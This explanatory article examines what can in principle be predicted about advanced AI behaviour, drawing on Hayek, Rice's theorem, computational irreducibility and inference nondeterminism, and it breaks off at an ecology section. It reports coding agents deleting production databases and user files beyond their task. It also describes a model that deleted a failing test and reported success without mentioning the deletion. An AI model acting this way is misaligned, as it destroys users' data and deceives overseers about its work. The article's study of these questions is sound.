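# What kinds of prediction about advanced AI behaviour are possible in principle

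## What does it mean to predict a system's behaviour?

Predicting the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stating something about what it will do before it runs. The prediction can be exact, such as the next command a program will issue, or loose, such as the sort of mistake the program tends to make. Developers, regulators and users rely on predictions whenever they judge a system fit for use. They rely on them most when they call a system aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend, because that judgement extends to situations nobody has seen yet. Economists, ecologists and philosophers of science debated what one can predict about complicated systems long before present AI systems existed, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

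### Language models and agents

Most general-purpose AI systems are built around a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives out probabilities. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then combines these numbers, layer by layer, with a very large set of stored numbers called weights or parameters, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For example, it gives "Paris" nearly all of the probability after "The capital of France is", but divides it among several tokens after "My favourite colour is".

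A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. An algorithm runs the model over a vast body of text and, after each batch, changes the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Further training, on people's ratings of answers and on tasks with checkable results, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the measure of success, but not the individual weights, and no line of code in the finished model corresponds to a habit such as making a backup before deleting something. Reading the weights one by one is hopeless because there are so many of them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) puts the number at millions if not trillions of parameters inside highly nested nonlinear functions.

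To write a sentence, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Usually the pick is random and follows the model's probabilities, a procedure called sampling, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance enters. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, the program samples that token with probability

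p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A small T piles the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a large T spreads it out.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads files and one that runs commands. When the model's output contains a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs a final answer. A token sampled early can therefore change which file the model reads next, and a bad output can do damage before anyone sees it.

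Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a case from April 2026. A coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, erased the production database of a small software company, PocketOS, along with its backups. It took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. In July users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complained of similar losses. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reported the accounts of three developers, one of whom said that the damage began after the requested task was already complete. An entry in an incident database, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), puts the harm down to the way the model interpreted instructions and permissions. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.)

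A coding agent that might delete a user's files is a good test case for ideas about prediction, because deletion is easy to recognise and often hard to undo. What could someone predict about such an agent before it acts, and on what grounds?

### Predicting an instance and predicting a pattern

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished predicting a pattern from predicting its details. In his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, he imagined telling someone that the rug in his study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders. The listener can check whether this is true, even though it leaves out the colours, sizes and arrangement of the figures. A mineralogist who states that the crystals of some mineral are hexagonal makes a scientific claim of the same sort, which applies to any number of crystals without fully describing any of them.

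In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) used a ball game to illustrate what he called "pattern predictions". Someone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and which moves to expect or exclude. But nobody can calculate the result, because that would require knowing the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment.

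A *specific prediction* about AI is a claim about what one system will do in one situation. A *pattern prediction* is a claim about what kind of behaviour will or will not appear under stated general conditions.

A pattern prediction is more than a vague version of a specific prediction. Hayek argued that it has real content because observation can refute it, which is the test he credited to the philosopher Karl Popper for separating science from other claims. On this view, a theory's content lies in what it rules out. The statement about the rug rules out flowers. A single log entry could refute "The agent never issues a delete command for a file it has not first opened", whereas no record of the agent's actions could count against "The agent may behave unexpectedly". Hayek admitted that pattern predictions are second best to the predictions of physics, but he thought it more dangerous to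 pretend to exact knowledge that one does not have.

A prediction needs to specify its conditions as carefully as the behaviour. If nobody has written down beforehand what counts as a routine clean-up task, for example, a defender of the prediction can explain away any deletion that contradicts it by calling the task unusual.

### Organised and disorganised complexity

Physicists predict the pressure of a gas very well, even though a gas has far more molecules than an economy has buyers and sellers. So large numbers alone cannot explain why economists can predict only patterns. Hayek took his explanation from the mathematician Warren Weaver.

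*Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) notes that nineteenth-century mechanics can easily predict the motion of a single ball on a billiard table. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation is already impractical, purely because of the labour. With millions of balls, the problem becomes easier again if one asks different questions, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail per second or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. Weaver called problems of this kind disorganised complexity, and Hayek used the word "unorganized". The averages can be predicted reliably without tracking any single ball. Life insurers stay solvent by the same reasoning, although they don't know when any particular customer will die.

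These averages depend on the disorder. Weaver noted that if someone lined up the balls parallel to one rail and set them all rolling straight across the table, they would never collide with one another and the statistical method would fail. Many problems likewise involve numerous factors connected in a structured way. Weaver's examples include the ageing of an organism and the price of wheat. Hayek concluded that when the outcome depends on how the elements connect, predicting it requires information about the elements themselves, not just how often each type occurs.

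A trained language model is an organised system, because randomly shuffling its weights would turn its output to nonsense even though their average would stay the same. Yet the tasks people give an agent over a month may resemble the insurer's customers, with many separate cases, each of them opaque, and a fairly steady rate of accidents. Weaver stressed that statistics work even when individual events are a mystery, so we can still get sound figures on how often an organised system fails.

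Correlated errors are the main concern. A million copies of one model have the same weights, so they also have the same flaws. If an update to a popular program gives all of them the same confusing folder name, they will make errors at the same time, whereas deaths among an insurer's customers rarely coincide outside an epidemic.

### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek thought the main obstacle to specific prediction was that nobody can collect all the particular facts. If someone had them, he said in his Nobel lecture, a computer could put them into the formulas and derive the answer. Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, calls this the data problem and finds a second obstacle implicit in Hayek's writings, the theory problem. A theory can have gaps, so that even someone with every relevant fact could not derive the answer from it. For instance, an economist's equations leave out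 whatever psychology or history contributes to an event.

Scheall places predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how much they rule out. A prediction that excludes every possible event except one has degree 1, and a statement without empirical content has degree 0. A complete theory with none of its values filled in gives a "mere" pattern prediction, which falls between the two, and the degree rises as data are added. A theory with gaps gives only part of the pattern. Scheall argues that no general rule can rank a complete theory without data against an incomplete theory with all its data, because the ranking depends on the case and on what is missing.

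The data problem is considerably different for a learned model. No economist can list what every buyer knows, but the developer of a language model has the exact value of every weight, and anyone else can have them too if the developer publishes them. The developer doesn't have the future inputs, such as the request a user will type, the names of the folders on that user's disk, or the error message a tool will return partway through a task. For a chatbot the missing input may be a single message, but for an agent it includes much of the state of someone else's computer, which the agent's own actions keep changing.

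Whether we lack a theory of a system's behaviour depends on what we want to predict. Nguyen points out that neural networks are software, specified entirely in mathematics and code, so the limits of prediction arise less from a mismatch between theory and reality than from how intelligible the systems are. We can calculate the next token from the weights, the input and the random draws used in sampling. But this theory describes tokens and has no term for "a file the user still needs". Predicting when an agent will destroy such files requires a shorter theory that includes terms like that, and such theories exist so far only in fragments. Running the model on one input gives the answer for that input but no rule for predicting the next. The agent's behaviour also depends on the user and the other software on the machine, and nobody has a full specification of those.

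### Five claims about one agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free disk space by deleting old build files, the intermediate files that programming tools leave behind. A nearby folder named "output_old" holds the only copy of a client's photographs. Before the agent starts, someone might make any of the following claims (the figures and the mechanism are invented).

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
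| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific prediction | In this session the agent will delete "output_old". | The session ends and the folder is still there. |
| Pattern prediction | When the purpose of a folder is unclear in a clean-up task, the agent deletes it without looking inside. | The agent opens such folders, or asks the user, before deleting. |
| Statistical claim | Over clean-up requests drawn at random from this company's customers, the agent deletes something the user wanted in 2 runs out of 1,000. | A large random sample shows a clearly different rate. |
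| Mechanistic claim | The agent deletes a folder when an internal signal for "leftover" is strong, and the word "old" in a name strengthens that signal. | Researchers suppress the signal and the deletions continue as before. |
| Structural claim | The agent cannot delete the photographs, because the operating system lets it change nothing outside the build folder. | The photographs disappear while the restriction is in force. |

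A *statistical claim* is about how often a behaviour occurs over a stated distribution of situations. A *mechanistic claim* about behaviour follows from an account of the computation inside the model. A *structural claim* follows from how a system is built or constrained, and holds whatever the details of the model inside it.

These kinds overlap because "specific" and "pattern" describe the content of a prediction, while "mechanistic" and "structural" describe the grounds for it. For example, "the agent never deletes anything outside the build folder" is a pattern prediction, which one engineer may believe because of the permission settings and another because of a study of the model's internals. "Statistical" partly describes both content and grounds, since a statistical claim predicts a rate and usually rests on a count of earlier runs.

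The statistical claims that companies publish about destructive actions are often comparisons. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This category includes deleting cloud data without approval. The evidence came from simulations of deployment, the use of a model by real users after its release. So OpenAI had in a sense forecast the kind of problem that users then reported, though not which users would lose files. A few months later, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss. Such claims depend on the situations in which the models were tested. If users' tasks differ from the tested ones, which is known as distribution shift, the rate may differ too.

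A mechanistic claim needs more evidence than a suggestive signal. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test. The model deleted that test's file and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. As it did so, an internal feature (a recurring pattern of activity that researchers can pick out and label) related to self-aware rule-breaking became active. Other internal signs pointed to latent reasoning about how a grader would judge the deletion, but Anthropic did not test whether these had any causal effect on the output.

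Other experiments in the same card intervened on internal directions, with effects that few people would have guessed from the directions' labels. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings, directions associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed increased destructive behaviour, apparently by cutting deliberation short, while directions associated with frustration or paranoia reduced it.

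Structural claims fail when their assumptions are false. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be set to ask permission before certain actions, but Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers prefer to let it run more freely, partly to save time. In one deletion that Fortune covered, the safety checks that should have prevented the loss were no longer in place. At PocketOS, the destructive call went to a cloud provider, so even the strictest limits on the local disk would not have stopped it. A claim becomes a *guarantee* when its author states its assumptions and the claim holds whenever they do, either with certainty or with a stated probability. For the photographs, the assumptions would include that the operating system enforces its permissions, that nobody has loosened them, and that the agent can't find a password that gives it access another way.

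### Intrinsic and realised predictability

When forecasts of an agent's deletions are wrong, the deletions may be partly a matter of chance, or the forecasters may have used a poor method. Ecologists face the same doubt about animal populations. *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, by Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues, distinguishes *realised predictability*, which is how well existing models predict a system, from *intrinsic predictability*, which is how well the best possible model could predict it.

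*Enhancing Predictability Assessment* (Bezbochina, Stavinova and colleagues, 2023) defines realised predictability as a function ρ(m, S) of the forecasting model m and the system S, whereas intrinsic predictability depends on S alone. It estimates intrinsic predictability as sup_m ρ(m, S), the upper limit of what any forecasting model achieves. Nobody can try every model, so the highest ρ achieved so far is only a lower bound on the system's intrinsic predictability.

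If the gap between the two is wide, better data or a better model should help, and if it is narrow, the forecasts are already about as good as they will get. Pennekamp and colleagues add that poor observation loses information the system carries, making it look more random than it is. Logs that record an agent's commands but leave out the contents of the folders would have this effect. Results also depend on how far ahead one looks, and the forecast horizon is the point beyond which forecasts are no longer good enough to use.

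Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, bring the subject to AI and change the target. They want to predict the *validity* of what a system does, meaning whether the result will be correct, safe or good by some other measure, and they leave the exact output aside. A firm may want a surprising marketing speech from a model and still want to know in advance that the speech will not be offensive. Their measure of unpredictability, slightly simplified, is

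Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ].

V stands for validity and H for the history so far, including the task, the system and the user. The predictor p̂ gives a probability for each value of V, v is the value that occurs, and S (here a scoring rule) penalises the predictor for being wrong. F_b is the family of predictors available on a budget b of data, computing power and other resources. Q is the average penalty of the best predictor in F_b. When the budget is small, Q may depend as much on the predictors as on the system. As the family and the budget grow, Q moves towards intrinsic predictability.

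For a fully deterministic system, Q is zero if the family contains all computable functions, although finding the perfect predictor may be intractable. If the system is partly random, Q stays above zero. For example, if a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the measure with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average validity of 62.5 per cent. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Such formulas cannot predict the failures of two other systems. Although all six have the same average, a passenger could tell in advance which trips to avoid with only some of them.

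The same exercise applies to the coding agent. Suppose it destroys wanted files in 1 per cent of runs. If the losses occur at random, the best possible forecast is 1 per cent for every run, with an expected squared error of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. This error is small, but the forecast doesn't help the user decide when to step in. If instead the agent destroys files in every run that meets a folder with "old" in its name, and in no others, a predictor that reads folder names makes no errors, and the user can prevent the losses by renaming the folder.

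Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system predictably works its *validity envelope*. They define it as the largest set of situations in which average validity stays above one threshold and the predictor's error stays below another. Someone who knows the envelope can use an unreliable agent safely by not giving it tasks outside the envelope. The definition needs a threshold on validity as well as one on error, because an agent that destroyed the user's files every time would be perfectly predictable.

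## If every weight is known, why can a model's next action still be unpredictable?

A developer can calculate a language model's next token from its weights and its input, but some writers argue that nobody can predict what an advanced AI system will do, however much they know about it. They base this on theorems about computer programs, the time and computing power that long calculations need, and the idea that a mind cannot foresee the choices of a more capable one. Their conclusion is stronger than these arguments justify, though some of the obstacles they describe are real.

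### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a solver existed. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the solver on the second program's own code, then loops forever if the solver's answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". The answer would be wrong either way, so the solver cannot exist.

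In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. *Rice's theorem* is that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

The proof turns any such decision program into a solution of the halting problem. Take a property P, and assume that a program which never outputs anything lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose some program G that has P. To find out whether a program M stops on input i, write a new program N that does the following with any input x:

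1. Run M on i and throw away the result.
2. Run G on x and output the result.

If M stops on i, N behaves exactly like G, so it has P. If M never stops on i, N never reaches the second step, outputs nothing and lacks P. Anyone who could always decide whether N has P could therefore always decide whether M stops on i, which Turing proved impossible.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI. It assumes we already have a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is aligned. Even with a perfect judge, no program can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass.

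Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from deciding whether a particular function has a property. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are pessimists about prediction, concede the same point in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They point out that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it works as a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

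### One network and 10^5000 prompts

The theorem does not apply to a language model with fixed weights and a limit on input length. As Melo and colleagues explain, such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic between input and output, so it always stops. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one could run the network on each and apply the judge to every result. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes perhaps the most thorough recent case for pessimism in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, but still accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed, finite system.

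Nobody could carry out the search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

A computer that checked a billion billion prompts a second for a billion billion seconds, which is more than twice the age of the universe, would check 10^36 prompts. If every one of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were such a computer, together they would check 10^116. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but leaving those out doesn't help much. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position in a 1,000-token prompt, there would still be 10^1,000 prompts, and coding agents routinely read far more than 1,000 tokens.

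A property can be provable even when this number is large. A short proof about how a multiplication routine works covers every pair of numbers, so nobody tests each pair. But we rarely know enough about a trained network's structure to write such a proof, which is Scheall's theory problem again.

Gumbau Mezquita tries to re-establish the impossibility for finite systems. Checking a fixed system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so, if a standard conjecture holds, no method stays efficient as the systems and specifications grow. The paper gives the example of chess, which has only about 10^44 positions, still too many for any computer to go through. The paper also notes that a worst-case result is compatible with many easy cases. Gumbau Mezquita then uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. Most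 developers need much less than that, since they know roughly which machines their model will run on.

Systems that rewrite themselves are a harder case. Suppose an update rule turns each program into its successor, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further technical conditions, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, keeping the same safety status after the update. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

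That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which is about all programs and does not rule out proofs about a particular series of them. Imagine an agent that rewrites its planning code every night but sends all its commands through a filter that blocks file deletions and that the agent cannot alter. Even if no two versions of the agent behave alike, an engineer could prove on the first day that none of them will delete a file.

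Agents raise a related problem even when their weights never change. Melo and colleagues note that even if a network always stops, a program that runs it in a loop might not. Engineers usually cap the number of steps to prevent this. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation, so they think developers have to show that a system won't run arbitrary programs.

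A coding agent's behaviour can easily depend on an undecidable question. Suppose a user says, "When my script has finished, delete the temporary folder." Whether the agent will ever delete the folder depends on whether the script stops, and no general method can determine that for every script. But the undecidability comes from the user's script, so we can still predict with some confidence that the agent will wait for the script and, if it finishes, delete the right folder. That is the prediction the user cares about. Undecidability is a problem for a safety claim only when the bad behaviour itself depends on the result of an arbitrary computation.

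### Running a copy

Some predictions are possible but no faster than waiting to see what happens. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2003), the physicist Stephen Wolfram points out that we can find where the Earth will be in a million years by putting a number into a formula, without following a million orbits. He thinks many processes allow no such shortcut. A process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its state after n steps any faster than by working through the steps.

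Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) looked for a precise definition of computational irreducibility in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They argue that requiring every predictor to pass through exactly the same states as the system would be too strict, because a predictor could pass through slightly different states and save no work. Their definition allows for this and still implies that no calculation of the nth state is faster than simulating the system. They add that irreducibility only makes sense for a whole family of results, because the fastest program for any single result is one that prints the answer.

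Predicting an irreducible process takes a lot of computation, even for someone who knows its starting state perfectly. Irreducibility therefore differs from chaos, in which small errors in the measured starting state grow until forecasts become useless.

Running a program is one way to predict it. An exact copy of a model, given the same input and the same random numbers, gives the same output. If the copy finishes first, because it has faster hardware or because someone holds the original back, its output is a correct specific prediction. This can be quite practical for a coding agent, since an engineer can duplicate the user's disk, run the agent on the duplicate and see what has disappeared. Yampolskiy takes Wolfram's idea to mean that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them, which leaves this method open. A more recent article, *Neurodivergent influenceability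 in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argues from theorems by Gödel and Turing that powerful enough AI models will be irreducible and unpredictable, but a copy would still predict such a model's output under the same conditions.

An irreducible system can therefore have perfect intrinsic predictability, in the previous section's sense, but predicting it takes about as much computation as the original run. Running a copy can also be dangerous, because the copy can do as much damage as the original unless its actions are contained. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter restatement of the pessimists' case, accepts that one can learn what a chess program values by running it, but does not accept that one should try this with a potentially dangerous general AI.

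Irreducibility also applies only to predictions at full detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the blocks. If f is the original rule, g the new one and C the step from cells to blocks, they required that

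C( f^(T·t) (a) ) = g^t ( C(a) )

for every starting row a and every number of steps t, where T is the number of original steps that make up one step of the new rule. In words, running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring first and running the simpler system.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules for blocks of cells in 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 when all three are 1, and as 0 otherwise, the blocks follow rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state. Rule 110 can carry out any computation and is therefore irreducible, but Israeli and Goldenfeld noticed that it never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. So anyone can rule out some behaviour of this irreducible system with certainty, without running it.

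The researchers call the rule 110 example trivial, and they found their block descriptions by trial and error. They found none for the remaining 16 rules and don't know whether a bigger search would have helped. The experiment proves that irreducible detail and predictable patterns can occur in the same system. It doesn't show that a language model has a useful coarse description, let alone one with a term for "a file the user still needs".

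### What a copy cannot supply

A replay can reliably predict an agent's actions only if its inputs match the real ones, and the developer lacks most of these in advance. Even a copy of the user's disk goes out of date if a colleague then saves a new file in the folder. At PocketOS, a rehearsal would also have needed a simulated cloud provider that responded like the real one, because a customer cannot copy the provider's servers.

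The random draws used in sampling are another missing input. A developer who controls the random number generator can reuse the same numbers and get the same choices. Anyone else can run the copy many times and count how often it takes each action. If it deletes the folder in 30 of 1,000 runs, the engineer can estimate a deletion rate of about 3 per cent in this situation, but still doesn't know what the copy will do in the next run.

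Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make a model's answers repeatable, even though the program then always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

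The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition matters. (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the much larger number, whereas 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The answer to one person's question therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had instead blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which might finish their work in a different order each time.

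When the company rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the system slower. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved one. This source of unpredictability therefore limits realised predictability but not intrinsic predictability. Whoever runs the server can choose to remove it, but a user of an ordinary commercial service cannot.

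Rounding errors this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another run of the same model put "have" ahead by 46.65 to 46.64. Once two runs pick different tokens, each continues from different text and their answers diverge. The researchers tested four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always picking the most probable token. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both variations disappeared when the model used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

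The 9-point variation in accuracy looks alarming partly because the test, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, so the variation amounts to about three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Averages over many cases were much steadier than individual answers, similar to Weaver's billiard balls.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats that round numbers differently. Depending on the model and the test, 49 to 100 per cent of the outputs differed. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short programs, the texts were identical in only 26.2 per cent of cases, but in 97.6 per cent either both programs worked or both failed. Someone predicting only whether a program would work could therefore have ignored most of the differences in wording.

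Results were less stable when the same model solved school mathematics problems. The change of format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, for 19 per cent of prompts. A similar flip could decide whether a coding agent opens a folder or deletes it. A forecaster can use the model's own probabilities to find the near-ties where such flips can happen. In one of the experiments by Du and colleagues, the typical gap between the scores of the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where the outputs split, and 5.9 at comparable points where they agreed. If "open" and "delete" score almost the same in a test run, an engineer knows not to rely on that run to predict what the agent will do.

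### Does a predictor have to be as intelligent as the system?

The arguments so far apply to simple programs as much as to clever ones. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes intelligence itself the obstacle. His thesis is that we cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if we know its final goals. He gives a proof by contradiction:

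1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.
2. The person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so the supposition is false.

The move from the second step to the third needs more support. Predicting some of a system's decisions doesn't make anyone as smart as the system. A beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's move with certainty when only one move is legal. So the supposition has to cover all the system's decisions, or at least all the difficult ones. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists Yampolskiy's paper under a longer title with this qualification, which refers to predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent.

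The person also has to predict unaided. Someone who runs a copy of the superintelligence can read its decisions off a screen and could then act on them. We might say that the person and the computer together are as smart as the superintelligence, but this doesn't contradict the definition, which compares the superintelligence with people alone. A prediction can also be correct but too slow to count as intelligent. An engineer who spends a month calculating what a paused system will do next has predicted it, but would still lose to it at any timed game.

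*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* repairs the proof by adding the premise that a more intelligent agent has a better model of the world. To predict agent A, a less intelligent agent B would then have to reach A's conclusions using a worse model. The essay considers it implausible in practice that B could make up for this with a simpler or faster method, partly because artificial networks already run much faster than human thought.

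This version of the argument is stronger, but it assumes only that A is better than B overall. B may know less than A about nearly everything and still know more about the matter at hand, or about A itself. For example, a system's developer can inspect its weights, its training data and its behaviour on millions of earlier tasks, and can use them to predict some of its actions without being more capable than the system. B will likely miss some of A's better ideas, but that doesn't make every action of A unpredictable to B.

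*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of symbols up to a high level of complexity must be very complex itself, even with unlimited data and computing power. Complexity here is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence or makes the predictions. Some simple predictors can still learn sequences vastly more complex than themselves. For example, a million random digits followed by endless zeros can't be described briefly, but a predictor that always guesses zero makes no mistakes once the random digits end. Complexity is not the same as intelligence, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that Yampolskiy's claim is much more likely to hold for a predictor of everything than for a predictor of one kind of behaviour.

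Yampolskiy writes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical prediction that is better than random, and that we can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not tell which moves it would make, but they expected it to try to win. Yampolskiy still concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This conclusion assumes that safety requires us to know the specific actions. The agent with the filter shows that it sometimes doesn't, because we can know that the agent's deletions will fail without guessing its plans.

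### What alignment requires us to predict

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that all work on AI safety aims at systems whose outcomes fall within some target set. The set could be as modest as "the system does not lie to its operators" or as ambitious as a permanent utopia. To know that a system is aligned, we have to know that its behaviour will tend to stay in the set. They call this the *prediction problem* and consider it more fundamental than the alignment problem.

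Knowing a system's goals would solve the problem if engineers had written them directly into the system, but the most capable systems do not have goals of this kind. A "goal", or "utility function", can also mean a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits "like" carrots because they eat them. Knowing a goal in this sense already requires predicting the behaviour. If the goal is instead something the system learned in training, we have to find out what it learned. For example, a robot that has learned to reach a red square in a maze might start painting the floor red once it has access to paint.

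They then argue that the prediction problem may be insoluble, citing Rice's theorem and what they call the self-prediction argument. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before it has deliberated. Suppose an algorithm could predict whether a certain AI system would stay in the target set. The algorithm would have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so no such algorithm exists.

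The paper discusses several ways out, including that the predictor might be more complex than the system without being intelligent, or that engineers might find a way to stop the system from running the predictor. It finds neither promising. It concedes that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, because people make these about themselves all the time. For example, someone can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

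The argument has another gap, because it is possible to predict an outcome with certainty without predicting what the system will decide. If the operating system blocks all changes outside the build folder, an agent may deliberate about deleting the client's photographs, which are stored elsewhere, and come to either conclusion, but the photographs survive in both cases. An algorithm that checks the permissions can predict this with certainty, provided the permissions hold, but the agent can't learn from that prediction what it will decide.

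Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask that probabilistic predictions come with provable error margins, and they doubt that any method provides these for generally intelligent systems. They also cite the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result in control theory, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be as complex as the AI and need predicting just as much. But how detailed a controller's model must be depends on what it has to keep constant. A thermostat keeps a room warm by distinguishing only "too cold" from "warm enough", without modelling the air currents.

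Their first premise is also correct but requires less than it may seem to. They say that safety doesn't require us to predict every output. Suppose the target set for a clean-up task contains every run in which the user's wanted files survive. An agent can delete the build files in any order, use any of a dozen commands and describe its work in any words, and the run will still be in the set. The developer only has to predict whether the wanted files survive, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues call validity. This is a pattern prediction, with a probability attached if necessary, and none of the arguments above shows that it is impossible for a particular system.

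Prediction can still be very hard when every weight is known, and how hard depends largely on which set of outcomes the developer is trying to predict. "The agent issues no delete command outside the build folder" concerns only the agent's own actions, and the developer can check it against a log. "The user loses nothing of value" also depends on which files the user needs, which may not be written down anywhere. To predict that "humanity is better off", the developer would have to forecast how millions of people and institutions will respond to the system, and the weights contain very little of that information.

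## What have ecologists learned about what can be forecast?

Ecologists have argued for decades about how much they can predict. Like a large AI system, a lake has many parts that affect one another, and its managers want to know about that particular lake rather than lakes in general. *The practice of prediction* (Pennekamp, Adamson and colleagues, 2017) recommends asking how well someone can predict a given quantity over a given time, instead of whether ecology is predictable at all. For example, if roads and fields break up a forest, it may be easy to predict that some bird species will vanish from it within 100 years. It is harder to predict what percentage will vanish, and harder still to predict which ones.

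### How far ahead a forecast is useful

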